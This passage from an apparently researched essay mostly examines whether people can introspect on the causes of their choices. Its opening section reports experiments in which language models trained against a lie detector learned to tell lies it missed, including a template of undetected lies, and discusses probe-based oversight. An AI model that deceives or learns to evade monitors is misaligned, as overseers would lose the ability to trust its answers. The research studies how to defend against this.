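The second row shows more than a model taking its chances. If the detector catches 57% of lies, the average value of a lie is

0.43 × 2 + 0.57 × (−1) = 0.29

which is well below the 1 for telling the truth. A model that lied at random would therefore have done worse than an honest one. It must have learned which lies the detector misses, and nearly all its answers did score below the detector's threshold. DPO gave the model less opportunity to discover this, and kept lies below 25% with reasonably good detectors.

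A penalty for moving too far from the starting model also helped. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying down towards zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting the answers all followed a template beginning "Responding with caution". Even in deceptive models, many lies still scored much higher on the detector than honest answers did. A lower threshold would have caught more of these lies, but it would also have flagged more honest answers.

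The two experiments gave their models different incentives. In the hallucination experiment, a false correction that the probe missed could earn at most the same reward as a true one, whereas the lie detector experiment gave extra reward for undetected lies. The second set-up is more pessimistic but may be realistic wherever users prefer a pleasant falsehood. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, and separate monitors that are not used in training. They are unsure what will happen with larger models, whose lies are easier to detect but which may need fewer examples to learn to evade detection.

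In both experiments, the reward came from activations of the original model, so neither shows what happens when a model can increase its reward by changing its own activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a preliminary comparison of several models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. A probe built for the original model worked almost as well after training, but the activations had hardly changed, so the paper draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning in general.

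Developers can also retrain a probe as the network changes, much as Byrnes's predictors keep learning while a concept moves to new cells. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) does this with a simple probe that predicts how well the model will do on a problem. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the actual results. But this probe supplies only the expected reward, and the reward itself comes from elsewhere, so the model gains little by skewing the probe's predictions.

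### Where evolution and AI training differ

Some researchers argue that an AI system might abandon the goals its developers intended, just as people use contraception even though evolution selected them for having descendants. Pope (2023) rejects this comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system suddenly becomes so capable that the methods that kept it aligned stop working.

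Pope mainly argues that evolution acts on people's values only through their genes. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution makes one small adjustment per generation. Developers can stop a training run, examine the model and change the rewards, but evolution never intervenes when a child starts to learn something that will lead to fewer descendants. Pope adds that people today learned their values in modern surroundings, so they are more like a new training run than a model that was trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern one.

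This weakens the pessimistic argument from contraception, but it also limits what Pope and Turner can infer from human kindness. If evolution is a poor model for AI training, their case has to rest on how people learn within a lifetime. Pope considers that a better comparison, but only because evolution is such a poor one. Children also learn with human brains and innate drives, among people who can reward and restrain them, and an AI system may have none of these.

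Being able to inspect a network also weakens Turner's analogy, but some of the difficulty remains. Pope is wary of alignment methods that depend on a network's internal structure, because a new architecture may need new tools. Gao's worry still applies, because retraining a probe takes someone who can label new examples correctly. People can do this for lies about an app, but perhaps not for concepts that only the AI system understands.

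## Can a learner read the innate circuits that shape it?

Engineers can inspect a network's units in the middle of training, but a person has no such view of her own hypothalamus. She knows what her innate circuits do to her, for example by making her hungry, and would have to work out the rest. The argument that she can't read the rules these circuits follow has four steps:

1. An innate circuit takes in signals, combines them by some rule, and sends out the results.
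2. The learning system, which holds the concepts a person consciously thinks with, receives some of the results but not the rule.
3. She can therefore discover the rule only by working backwards from the results and whatever else she observes.
4. Many different rules would have given the same results in the situations she has been in.

The first half of this argument comes from Byrnes's division of the brain in *Two subsystems*. The rest draws on ordinary statistics and a problem that AI researchers have studied in machines. *Two subsystems* doesn't argue that people can't work out the rules, and none of the theorists discussed below put the argument in quite this form.

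Turner's problem was that the genome can't specify where a learned concept is stored in the brain. The innate circuits, by contrast, are connected to the learning system. Those connections carry rewards and feelings, but not information about how the circuits produced them.

### What hunger leaves out

Byrnes discusses hunger in *Re SMTM*, a reply to a blog series that explained the mind as a set of thermostat-like controllers. Hunger depends partly on AgRP/NPY neurons in the hypothalamus. Ghrelin, a hormone from an empty stomach, excites them, while peptide YY from a full gut and leptin from fat cells inhibit them. Their activity leads to the feeling of hunger (indirectly, Byrnes thinks) and makes the body use less energy to keep warm.

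His diagram of such a circuit, using the need to urinate as an example, shows three signals going to the learning system. One produces the feeling and probably arrives in a part of the cortex called the insula. Another makes the feeling unpleasant and its relief pleasant. The third forces attention onto the feeling, making it hard to think about anything else. These signals can conflict. An anxious person finds it unpleasant to think about what might go wrong, which should discourage the thought, but her attention keeps returning to it.

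A hungry person therefore gets more than a bare reward, but she still can't recover the inputs. Imagine a much simpler circuit that adds two numbers:

hunger = emptiness of the stomach + shortage of fat

A woman who has skipped lunch might have 3 + 0, while one who has eaten lunch but has been dieting for months might have 1 + 2. Both have a hunger of 3, and neither can tell from the strength of the feeling which sum produced it. They may have other clues, such as a rumbling stomach, but those come from outside the feeling. Real hunger has a similar ambiguity. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, explains that when body fat falls below a set amount, people get hungrier than they need to be to replace the energy they have used. He adds that hunger makes food more pleasant, and pleasant food makes people eat more, so it is also hard to tell how much of an urge to eat comes from the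 body and how much from how pleasant the food is.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person can learn about hunger's purpose from feeling hungry. Matthen argues that hunger is a desire to eat, which gives a person a reason to eat but isn't itself based on any further reason. On his view, someone who feels hungry already knows what the circuit is pushing her towards. Patrick Butlin drew on animal experiments in 2017 to argue that hunger changes how rewarding food is, rather than being a desire. If so, she may have to learn from experience that she needs food. Both views are about the feeling of hunger, and neither implies that a hungry person can detect leptin.

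### Sugar, fat and a thousand slices of cake

A lifetime of experience can make up for what each feeling leaves out, but only if it is the right kind of experience.

Suppose a girl enjoys cake, and her innate circuit follows one of two rules. Rule A rewards sugar and rule B rewards fat. She gets a reward 90% of the time when the right ingredient is present and 10% of the time when it isn't. After each thing she eats, she can update her odds:

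new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance of this result under A ÷ chance of this result under B)

| What she eats | Is it rewarding? | Chance under A ÷ chance under B |
|---|---|---|
| Cake (sugar and fat) | Yes | 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 |
| Cake | No | 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1 |
| A boiled sweet (sugar only) | Yes | 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 |
| A boiled sweet | No | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9 |
| A spoonful of butter (fat only) | Yes | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9 |
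| A spoonful of butter | No | 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 |

If she starts with even odds and eats only cake, the odds will still be even after a thousand slices. One enjoyable boiled sweet raises the probability of rule A to 90%, and a second raises it to almost 99%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes perfect memory and reasoning, so a real child would do worse.

A learner that only tries to predict its rewards may never correct a mistake about what causes them. Suppose the simple predictor that learned about spiders and webs gets the cues "sweet" and "rich", and cake always produces a reward of 1. If only sugar matters, the correct weights are 1 for "sweet" and 0 for "rich". But the two cues are always active together, so their weights rise together until each is 0.5. The weights then add up to 1, so the predictor is right about every slice of cake and has no error left to learn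 from. In the same way, a brain can become very good at predicting its own reactions while being wrong about what causes them.

The girl also has an unrealistic advantage because she knows there are only two possible rules. People who have never heard of leptin can't consider a rule that includes it. Even if someone knew that a circuit used ten particular cues, each either present or absent, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A rule has to specify whether each combination produces a reward, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Most are extremely complicated, and it is reasonable to prefer simpler ones. But the explanation that seems simplest to people uses their learned concepts. They will say they are afraid of spiders, although on Byrnes's account the circuit responds to a certain shape and way of moving.

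She has little reason to correct this in ordinary life. A sensory proxy and the thing it stands for almost always occur together, so it is hard for a person to tell from experience which one she is responding to. Psychologists needed hundreds of people to separate the cues for recognizing siblings from beliefs about kinship, but most people have only a few siblings to compare.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

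AI researchers face a related problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), partly as a way to find the reward that a natural system, such as an animal, is optimizing. They characterized all the reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal, and a key difficulty was that there are so many. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good.

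More plausible rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a dog gets a reward of 10 for reaching home and loses 0.1 for each step, so it takes the shortest route. Now add a reward of 1 for every step towards home and subtract 1 for every step away. From five steps away, any route home earns 5 extra, because the dog has to make up for each step back with another step forward. The shortest route is still the best, so someone who watches the dog walk home can't tell whether it cares about each step towards home or only about arriving.

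The dog might be able to tell, because it would feel the reward at each step. Ng and Russell's result is about an observer who sees only behaviour, but a person also feels some of her rewards, so the result supports the argument about introspection only by analogy. The cake calculation applies more directly, because the girl feels the reward and still can't choose between the rules.

An agent that makes mistakes is harder still to interpret. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that behaviour can't be uniquely divided into what an agent wants and how it tries to get it. The woman who finished her dry cake because it was expensive may dislike waste and have acted sensibly, or she may care only about taste and have a bias. In principle, she could even want the opposite of everything she does and always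 choose badly. Observing her in more situations doesn't settle the matter, because each explanation can be made to fit whatever she does. Preferring simple explanations doesn't settle it either, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake. The woman can add her own feelings to the evidence, but if she takes regret at finishing the cake to favour the bias, she is assuming that regret is a sign of a mistake. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise point out that inferring a reward requires a model of how preferences lead to behaviour. They think the true relationship in humans is too complex to capture fully in a simple model.

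### Five theories that predict poor access

Several psychologists and philosophers have concluded that people know less about their own minds than they think. They reached this conclusion in different ways and disagree about what is hidden.

Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* describes specialized mental systems that he called modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of a module. One is "limited central accessibility", which means that the rest of the mind gets the module's output but little or nothing of the steps that led to it. Another is "informational encapsulation", which means that the module can't use most of what the person knows. The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates both. People can't observe how their visual system makes one line look longer, and it still looks longer after they measure both lines and find them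 equal.

Fodor applied this idea mainly to perception and language, and thought that reasoning and decision-making were not modular. According to *Modularity in cognition*, evolutionary psychologists instead proposed that many or most of the mind's systems, including those for reasoning and judgement, might be modules of some kind.

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, argue that people tend not to notice that such systems exist at all. Part of the reason is that the systems work quickly and without effort, so their results seem like plain facts about the world. The deeper reason they give is that a mechanism that produces only certain thoughts doesn't produce the alternatives that would make the pattern visible. For example, it seems natural to say that we should help a man who has had bad luck, and bizarre to say that he doesn't deserve help because of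 his bad luck, although this isn't a contradiction. Because the bizarre thought doesn't occur to people spontaneously, they don't wonder why they think he should be helped.

Language learning is a parallel case. A child learning English never considers that the plural of "cat" might be "tac", the same word backwards. This helps the child, who would otherwise have endless grammars to rule out, but it hampers linguists, who must imagine the impossible grammars to describe the possible ones.

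Cosmides and Tooby's main evidence about reasoning comes from a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. Suppose an astrologer claims that all Leos are brave. To find exceptions, one should check Leos and cowards, but fewer than 10% of people see this. If the rule is instead that children may eat the cookies only after making their beds, 70–90% correctly check the children who are eating cookies and those who haven't made their beds. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to an innate system for detecting cheats, whose logic people apply without being aware of it. Other psychologists, including Dan Sperber, explain the result by how people decide which information is relevant, without a special system for cheats. Turner doubts that the genome could build a cheat detector.

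The puzzle is better evidence that people can't report how they reason than that the reasoning is innate, because learned rules can be just as hard to report. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few can state the rule they are following. They must have learned it, since adjective order differs between languages. So a reaction that seems too obvious to explain could be either innate or learned.

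Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which doesn't mention innate modules, has two postulates, according to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*. The first is that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by observing what they do and in what circumstances. The second is that, to the extent that their inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they have to rely on the same external evidence as anyone watching them. For example, a man who takes a third sandwich may conclude that he was hungrier than he realized.

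Interpretations of Bem's self-perception theory differ on how much people know directly about their inner states. Sivacek (1978), in *A Critical Appraisal of Self-Perception Theory*, takes Bem to hold that people have no direct knowledge of states such as hunger and pain, and must infer them. But Greenwald (1975) cites a statement of the theory that limits the inference to cases where inner cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". On this weaker reading, a starving man doesn't need to infer his hunger from how much he eats.

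Peter Carruthers argued more generally in his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind* that people understand themselves with the same mental faculty they use to understand others. That faculty has access to what a person senses, including her mental images, bodily feelings and inner speech, but it must always infer her beliefs and decisions. Her inferences are usually better than an observer's because she has more evidence, such as the sentence "I should leave" running through her head.

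*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) argues that making up reasons for an action after taking it is useful. Instinct, habit and social norms often contain good information, but none of them works by weighing reasons. By asking what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, a person can put that information into a form she can reason with. For example, a boy might step back from a ledge by reflex and then decide that he did so because the rock looked loose. The rock had nothing to do with the reflex, but the belief that the ledge is dangerous may be true, and it will help him choose a path tomorrow.

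Cushman calls these explanations useful fictions. The abstract of his article, reposted by Ethical Psychology (2018), contrasts this with the traditional idea of self-perception, in which people infer unconscious reasons that really exist. The boy's step backwards was a reflex, so there were no reasons for him to find. His explanation is a kind of inverse reinforcement learning on himself. Many beliefs and desires would fit the same step, so he may not pick ones that match the circuit. On Cushman's view he doesn't need to, as long as the explanation improves his later decisions.

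| Theory | What a person has to go on | Where it predicts trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | The module's output | Questions about the steps in between |
| Cosmides and Tooby | Results that seem obvious | Noticing that there is anything to explain |
| Bem | Inner cues if they are strong, otherwise her behaviour | States with weak or ambiguous cues |
| Carruthers | Feelings, images and inner speech, as well as her behaviour | Beliefs and decisions, even when she feels certain |
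| Cushman | Actions that came from instinct, habit or norms | Naming the real cause of the action |

If Bem is right, strengthening an inner cue should make people rely less on their own behaviour. Experimenters used a similar idea to compare his theory with cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. According to Greenwald, reminding people of their original attitude should reduce the change in attitude if they are inferring attitudes from behaviour, and increase it if they are trying to relieve discomfort. But Greenwald doubted that experiments of this kind could decide between the theories.

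Carruthers's theory implies that brain damage or a developmental condition should not leave people able to interpret themselves but not others, or the reverse. Bem's theory doesn't require this, because it allows strong inner cues to give people knowledge that doesn't depend on interpretation. Cushman's theory needs a different kind of test, because a false explanation counts as a success if it leads to better choices.

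The theories of Fodor and of Cosmides and Tooby depend on specialized modules, and the other three are mostly about attitudes and reasons for acting. The argument about the learner needs only an innate circuit that sends the learning system its results but not the rule that produces them, so it could be right even if all five theories are wrong.

### What feelings and experiments can reveal

The philosopher Alex Byrne (not Steven Byrnes) defends a form of direct self-knowledge. His *Introspection and Evidence* considers the view that people always infer their mental states from evidence. It uses Krista Lawlor's example of Katherine, who lingers over the memory of holding a newborn while putting away her son's outgrown clothes, and feels something like envy when an acquaintance mentions being pregnant. Katherine sensibly infers that she wants another child, but she does so from feelings and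 memories she already knows she has.

If she had inferred those too, she would have needed still earlier evidence. Byrne thinks it is hard to maintain that this chain of evidence always ends outside the mind, and concludes that people know some of their mental states without evidence. He also warns that this doesn't make such knowledge reliable. A clairvoyant might name the winners of horse races without evidence and usually be wrong.

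If Byrne is right, a person can know directly that she is hungry or envious. This contradicts the strongest reading of Bem, but not the argument about the learner, which assumes that people have access to their feelings. Katherine's case shows how much those feelings can reveal. She found out what she wanted, and an observer who saw only her folding clothes probably would not have.

Feelings also indicate which circuit is active. Hunger, thirst and a full bladder feel different, and Steven Byrnes suggests that these differences make learning easier. If all three produced the same vague discomfort, a child would have to try food, water and the toilet in turn each time. People can therefore tell many of their drives apart by introspection and learn what satisfies each one without knowing the circuits' rules.

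Learners can also do experiments, and a few well-chosen ones can separate rules that years of ordinary experience can't. The girl who has eaten a thousand slices of cake can try sweets and butter separately. If rule A is correct, then out of ten foods that contain only one of the two ingredients, about nine will give the result that rule A makes likely and one will give the result that rule B makes likely. Each result shifts the odds by a factor of nine, and the one favouring rule B cancels one of the others. The remaining eight bring the odds to about 43 million to one in favour of rule A.

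In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show a similar result for inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. They study agents that usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one. The worse an option is, the less often they choose it, so an observer can tell from the frequency of their choices how strongly they prefer one option to another. In the simplest case, an agent that picks tea 73% of the time and coffee 27% of the time values tea more by ln(73 ÷ 27) ≈ 1 unit. When choices also affect the future, behaviour in a single environment still fits many rewards, but an observer can recover the reward, apart from a constant, by seeing the same agent in sufficiently different environments. This suggests that changing one's circumstances is a good way to learn about one's drives, although the paper isn't about introspection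 and real people's mistakes may not follow this pattern.

Such experiments are most useful when a person can perceive the relevant cues and change them separately. She can do this with sugar and fat, but she cannot feel her leptin level or raise it while keeping ghrelin constant. Physiologists can measure leptin with blood tests and change it separately with injections, and anyone can learn about their innate circuits by reading the findings, though not by introspection.

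Learning also makes the innate rule harder to infer from a reaction. An adult may enjoy a boiled sweet because her grandmother used to give them to her. If a learned predictor is causing the reaction, her pleasure is evidence about her own history, not about the innate rule. A newborn would be the cleanest subject for the test because it has had little time to form such associations, but it can't reason about the result.

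Cosmides and Tooby suggest a different remedy, studying minds unlike our own. Flies are attracted to the smell of dung, and a person who thinks about this may realize that dung is disgusting not in itself but because of something in her. Linguists got similar help from programming languages, which have grammars that no child would learn. Cosmides and Tooby accept that such comparisons show only what people are not. To find out what her disgust responds to, the person would still need a theory of what it evolved to do, and then tests on people who don't share her history with bad smells.

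## How well do people know the causes of their own choices?

Psychologists have mostly tested an easier kind of self-knowledge than knowing the rules of an innate circuit. They change something in a situation, check whether the change affects what people choose, and ask those people what influenced them. If people often miss a cause they could observe, they probably can't do much better with one in the hypothalamus. People seem very bad at explaining their choices in some of these experiments and surprisingly good in others, including a large one from 2025.

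### Stockings, nightgowns and detergent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Another 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the far right.

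In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs raised the share of students who gave the target answer (in this case Tide) from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

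People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect. A group of 152 students read a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some got a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description thought it had made the passage more moving.

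Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people explain a choice, they judge what would be a plausible cause, without consulting any memory of how they decided. If so, someone who didn't make the choice should give much the same explanation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file. They varied five things, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each fact had affected their ratings. Other women saw no file and estimated how such facts would affect their ratings.

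| Quality rated | Correlation between readers' reports and the true effects | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic results should count. The observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an explanation is evidence of introspective access only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

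They accepted that people know a great deal about themselves, including what they are feeling, what they are paying attention to and what they plan to do. They called these things "content" and distinguished them from the process that produces a judgement or a choice, which people may not be able to access at all.

### Could the shoppers have known?

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that participants in these experiments had no way to see the answer. The position effect shows up only when researchers compare many people's choices, and each shopper made only one. The detergent experiment has the same problem. Of 100 students who had learned the relevant word pair, about 20 named Tide, but about 10 of those 20 would have named it anyway. Those 10 were right to deny that the word pair had influenced them.

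This is a good objection to counting every denial as a mistake, but it doesn't show that people have introspective access, because someone who could observe her own thinking wouldn't need to compare herself with other people. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed for the students who would have named the target anyway. For each of eight target words, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The results ranged from 0% to 244%. For the word with the 244% result, at least 59% of the students who reported an influence must have been wrong.

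An older experiment is less open to the objection. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most of them soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even when he pressed them. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. Everyone in that group said the twirled weight had helped them and the swinging cord hadn't.

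The job applicant results are less precise than they look because each correlation in the table compares averages for only five facts. A correlation of 0.11 across five points has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.86 to 0.90. Averaging could also hide self-knowledge. If one reader gave the applicant extra credit for her looks, another marked her down for them, and both knew it, their effects and their reports would cancel out.

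Other critics, including Peter White, objected that the line between content and process is blurred. When an acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson recalled his mother's maiden name, he said he had done it by first thinking of his uncle's surname. Nisbett and Wilson counted the uncle's surname as an intermediate result, not as part of the process. But if every step that a person can report counts as content, no report could ever count as access to process, and the claim that people lack such access becomes impossible to test.

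*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have also confused a process with its causes. On this view, a shopper might know by introspection that she was comparing the stockings and that the last pair seemed best, but not know what made it seem best.

In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks reviewed the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions and found most of it weak. They suggested that the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it was worse than the one before. Position would then matter only because it determined which pair came last, and a shopper who denied choosing by position would be telling the truth about her rule. Nisbett and Wilson had also suggested that shoppers might put off choosing the garments they saw first. But no shopper seems to have mentioned the order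 as a reason, so the shoppers still left out something that affected their choice.

Hubacher Haerle, in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, objects to the assumption that an action has only one true cause. A woman who chose a nightgown for its fabric could be right that the fabric influenced her, even if she was wrong to deny that its position did too. This objection doesn't apply to the people who judged the stockings, since the pairs were identical and a difference in fabric couldn't explain their preference. Hubacher Haerle knows of no failed replications of the 1977 studies and cites two papers from the 1980s that defend them on this point.

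Wilson later narrowed the claim in his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves*. He accepted that the distinction between content and process had not held up well, and that people can know the causes of responses that come from conscious thought. He still denied that they have special access to the causes of responses produced by what he called the adaptive unconscious. Innate circuits would be among these inaccessible causes, but the stocking study can't show this, because people have no innate circuit for stockings.

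### Explaining what the other half of the brain did

Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, known as P.S., two pictures at the same time. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. When asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand, which the left half controls, and a shovel with his left hand.

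P.S., a split-brain patient, picked a shovel to go with a snow scene that only the right half of his brain had seen. The left half, which controlled his speech, had seen a chicken claw, and he picked a chicken to go with it. When Gazzaniga asked about the choices, P.S. replied without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His explanation for the shovel was a confabulation, a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for whatever the person does.

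Of the experiments in this section, this one most closely resembles Byrnes's picture of the brain. One part of the brain produced an action, and another part had to explain it without knowing the reason. An innate circuit that sends the learning system a reward but not the rule behind it would leave a person in a similar position.

Split-brain cases are weaker evidence about how often healthy people confabulate. Very few people have had split-brain surgery, and all of them had severe epilepsy beforehand. P.S. had also lost the connection that would normally have carried the information, so his mistake shows what people do when they lack information, not how often they lack it. The separation may also be less complete than the classic account suggests. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could say whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their visual field,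 but couldn't compare things shown to different halves of the brain.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After some of the choices, they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the swap at the time on only 13% of these trials, and the figure was no more than 26% even including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something.

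Most people went on to explain why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some named features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. Explanations of real choices and swapped ones differed little in how detailed, emotional or certain they were.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the method to moral opinions in 2012. They asked 160 people to rate how strongly they agreed with 12 statements, then used a hidden strip of paper to reverse the meaning of two. For example, they changed "forbidden" to "permitted" in a statement about whether governments should be allowed to monitor people's e-mail. When the participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer.

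These results show that people can easily produce reasons that didn't cause their choice. They are weaker evidence that people had no access to the real reasons when they chose. Someone holding a photograph may take the question to mean "What do you like about this face?" and answer that honestly. People also don't expect a researcher to swap their photographs, and a few may be too polite to mention it. People who miss the swap have mainly failed to remember or check which face they chose, and someone could remember that perfectly without knowing what caused the choice.

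Hubacher Haerle cites replications of the basic effect from 2014 and 2022. But its size depends on how carefully people examine their choice. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, and interviewed some participants to help them recall the moment of choosing before they saw the photograph again. These participants noticed about 80% of the swaps, compared with about a third for participants who weren't interviewed. This suggests that people had more information about their choices than they normally use, but it doesn't show that their recollections included the true causes.

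### Condemning an act without a reason

Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues gave 30 students a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, and keep it secret. Most of the students thought this was wrong. An interviewer then reminded them that no pregnancy could result and that the story mentioned no harm. Many ran out of reasons but didn't change their minds, and some said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He argued that moral judgements usually come from quick feelings, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

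The study, from 2000, was small and never appeared in a journal, though it became very well known. In 2015 Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman argued that the students probably had good reasons that the interviewer refused to accept. Their own participants tended to disbelieve the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought it was wrong to break such a norm even if nobody gets hurt. Once the researchers set aside everyone who endorsed either reason, almost nobody was dumbfounded.

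Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it caused the judgement. They counted people as having a harm-based reason only if they mentioned harm without prompting and applied the same principle to other situations where people risk hurting themselves. Few did so consistently, and many still admitted they had no reason for their judgement. The disagreement is partly about what counts as having a reason. Royzman and colleagues set a low standard, while McHugh and colleagues set one so high that many ordinary moral beliefs might also fail to meet it.

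Unlike choosing stockings, judging sibling incest may involve an innate reaction. If Lieberman and colleagues are right about how people recognize siblings, a student may condemn Julie and Mark partly because of how many years she lived with her own brother. She would be unlikely to mention this, even if she could give several other sensible reasons. But none of the dumbfounding studies described here tested this idea, so it depends on combining their results with those on siblings.

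### When people's reports match their choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary decisions. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each feature.

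A weight is a number that says how much a feature counts. If a woman uses only two features, the value of a home to her might be

value = 0.75 × size + 0.20 × kitchen quality

On scales from 0 to 1, a home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.3 for its kitchen is worth about 0.74 to her, and one that scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen is worth about 0.58. She will usually choose the first. Given enough of her choices, a researcher can estimate the weights that fit them best and compare these with the weights she reports.

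The researchers also asked about shortcuts, such as deciding based on a single feature and ignoring the rest. They then recruited observers, showed each one a participant's choices, and paid them more for more accurate guesses about how that person had decided.

| | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between fitted weights and the chooser's reports | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Average correlation between fitted weights and an observer's reports | 0.63 | 0.32 |
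| Choosers who correctly reported their whole method (17% by guessing) | 35% | 47% |

The choosers were more accurate than the observers, so they met Nisbett and Wilson's test. About half of those who chose between homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the average correlation was still 0.75 when they were excluded. In a second set of choices between homes, the average correlation was 0.86.

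These results surprised other researchers. Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 experts on decision-making, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior academics were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32.

The choosers might have beaten the observers without direct access to how they chose, by inferring their weights from things the observers didn't know, such as what homes they had lived in. But people with more experience of such choices weren't more accurate, and observers with similar backgrounds to the chooser did no better than other observers. Morris and colleagues consider introspection the more plausible explanation, though they accept that they haven't proved it. They suggest a stricter test: change people's choices with a subtle visual cue and see whether they can report how their way of choosing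 changed. This would be similar to the stockings experiment.

The task also made introspection easier, because participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the table listed every feature that could matter. Accuracy still ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who considered themselves good at introspection were not reliably more accurate.

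*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) found a weaker match between reported and fitted weights when people chose between imaginary high schools. In the first study, 191 people made 14 choices among three schools, each described by seven features such as its graduation rate. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.52. When the researchers simulated people who chose exactly according to the participants' reported weights, the same method gave 0.79, so the real participants reached about two-thirds of the practical maximum. Averages across the four studies ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and parents did no better than other people.

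Part of the difference comes from what the two teams measured. Morris and colleagues tested whether the features each person ranked highest counted most in that person's choices. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each feature, whether the people who claimed to give it the most weight really gave it more than others did. Suppose everyone cares far more about graduation rates than about other parents' opinions. A man who reports this will score well on the first measure, even if he has no idea how he differs from anyone else, but his knowledge won't improve the results on the second. This general knowledge can't explain why the choosers in the study by Morris and colleagues did better than the observers, though, because the observers had it too.

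Mistakes about weights can also affect decisions. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that in 16–21% of choices, the weights people reported would have led to a different school than the fitted weights. So a parent who asked someone else to pick a school according to her stated priorities might get one she wouldn't have picked herself.

### Predicting one's own hidden attitudes

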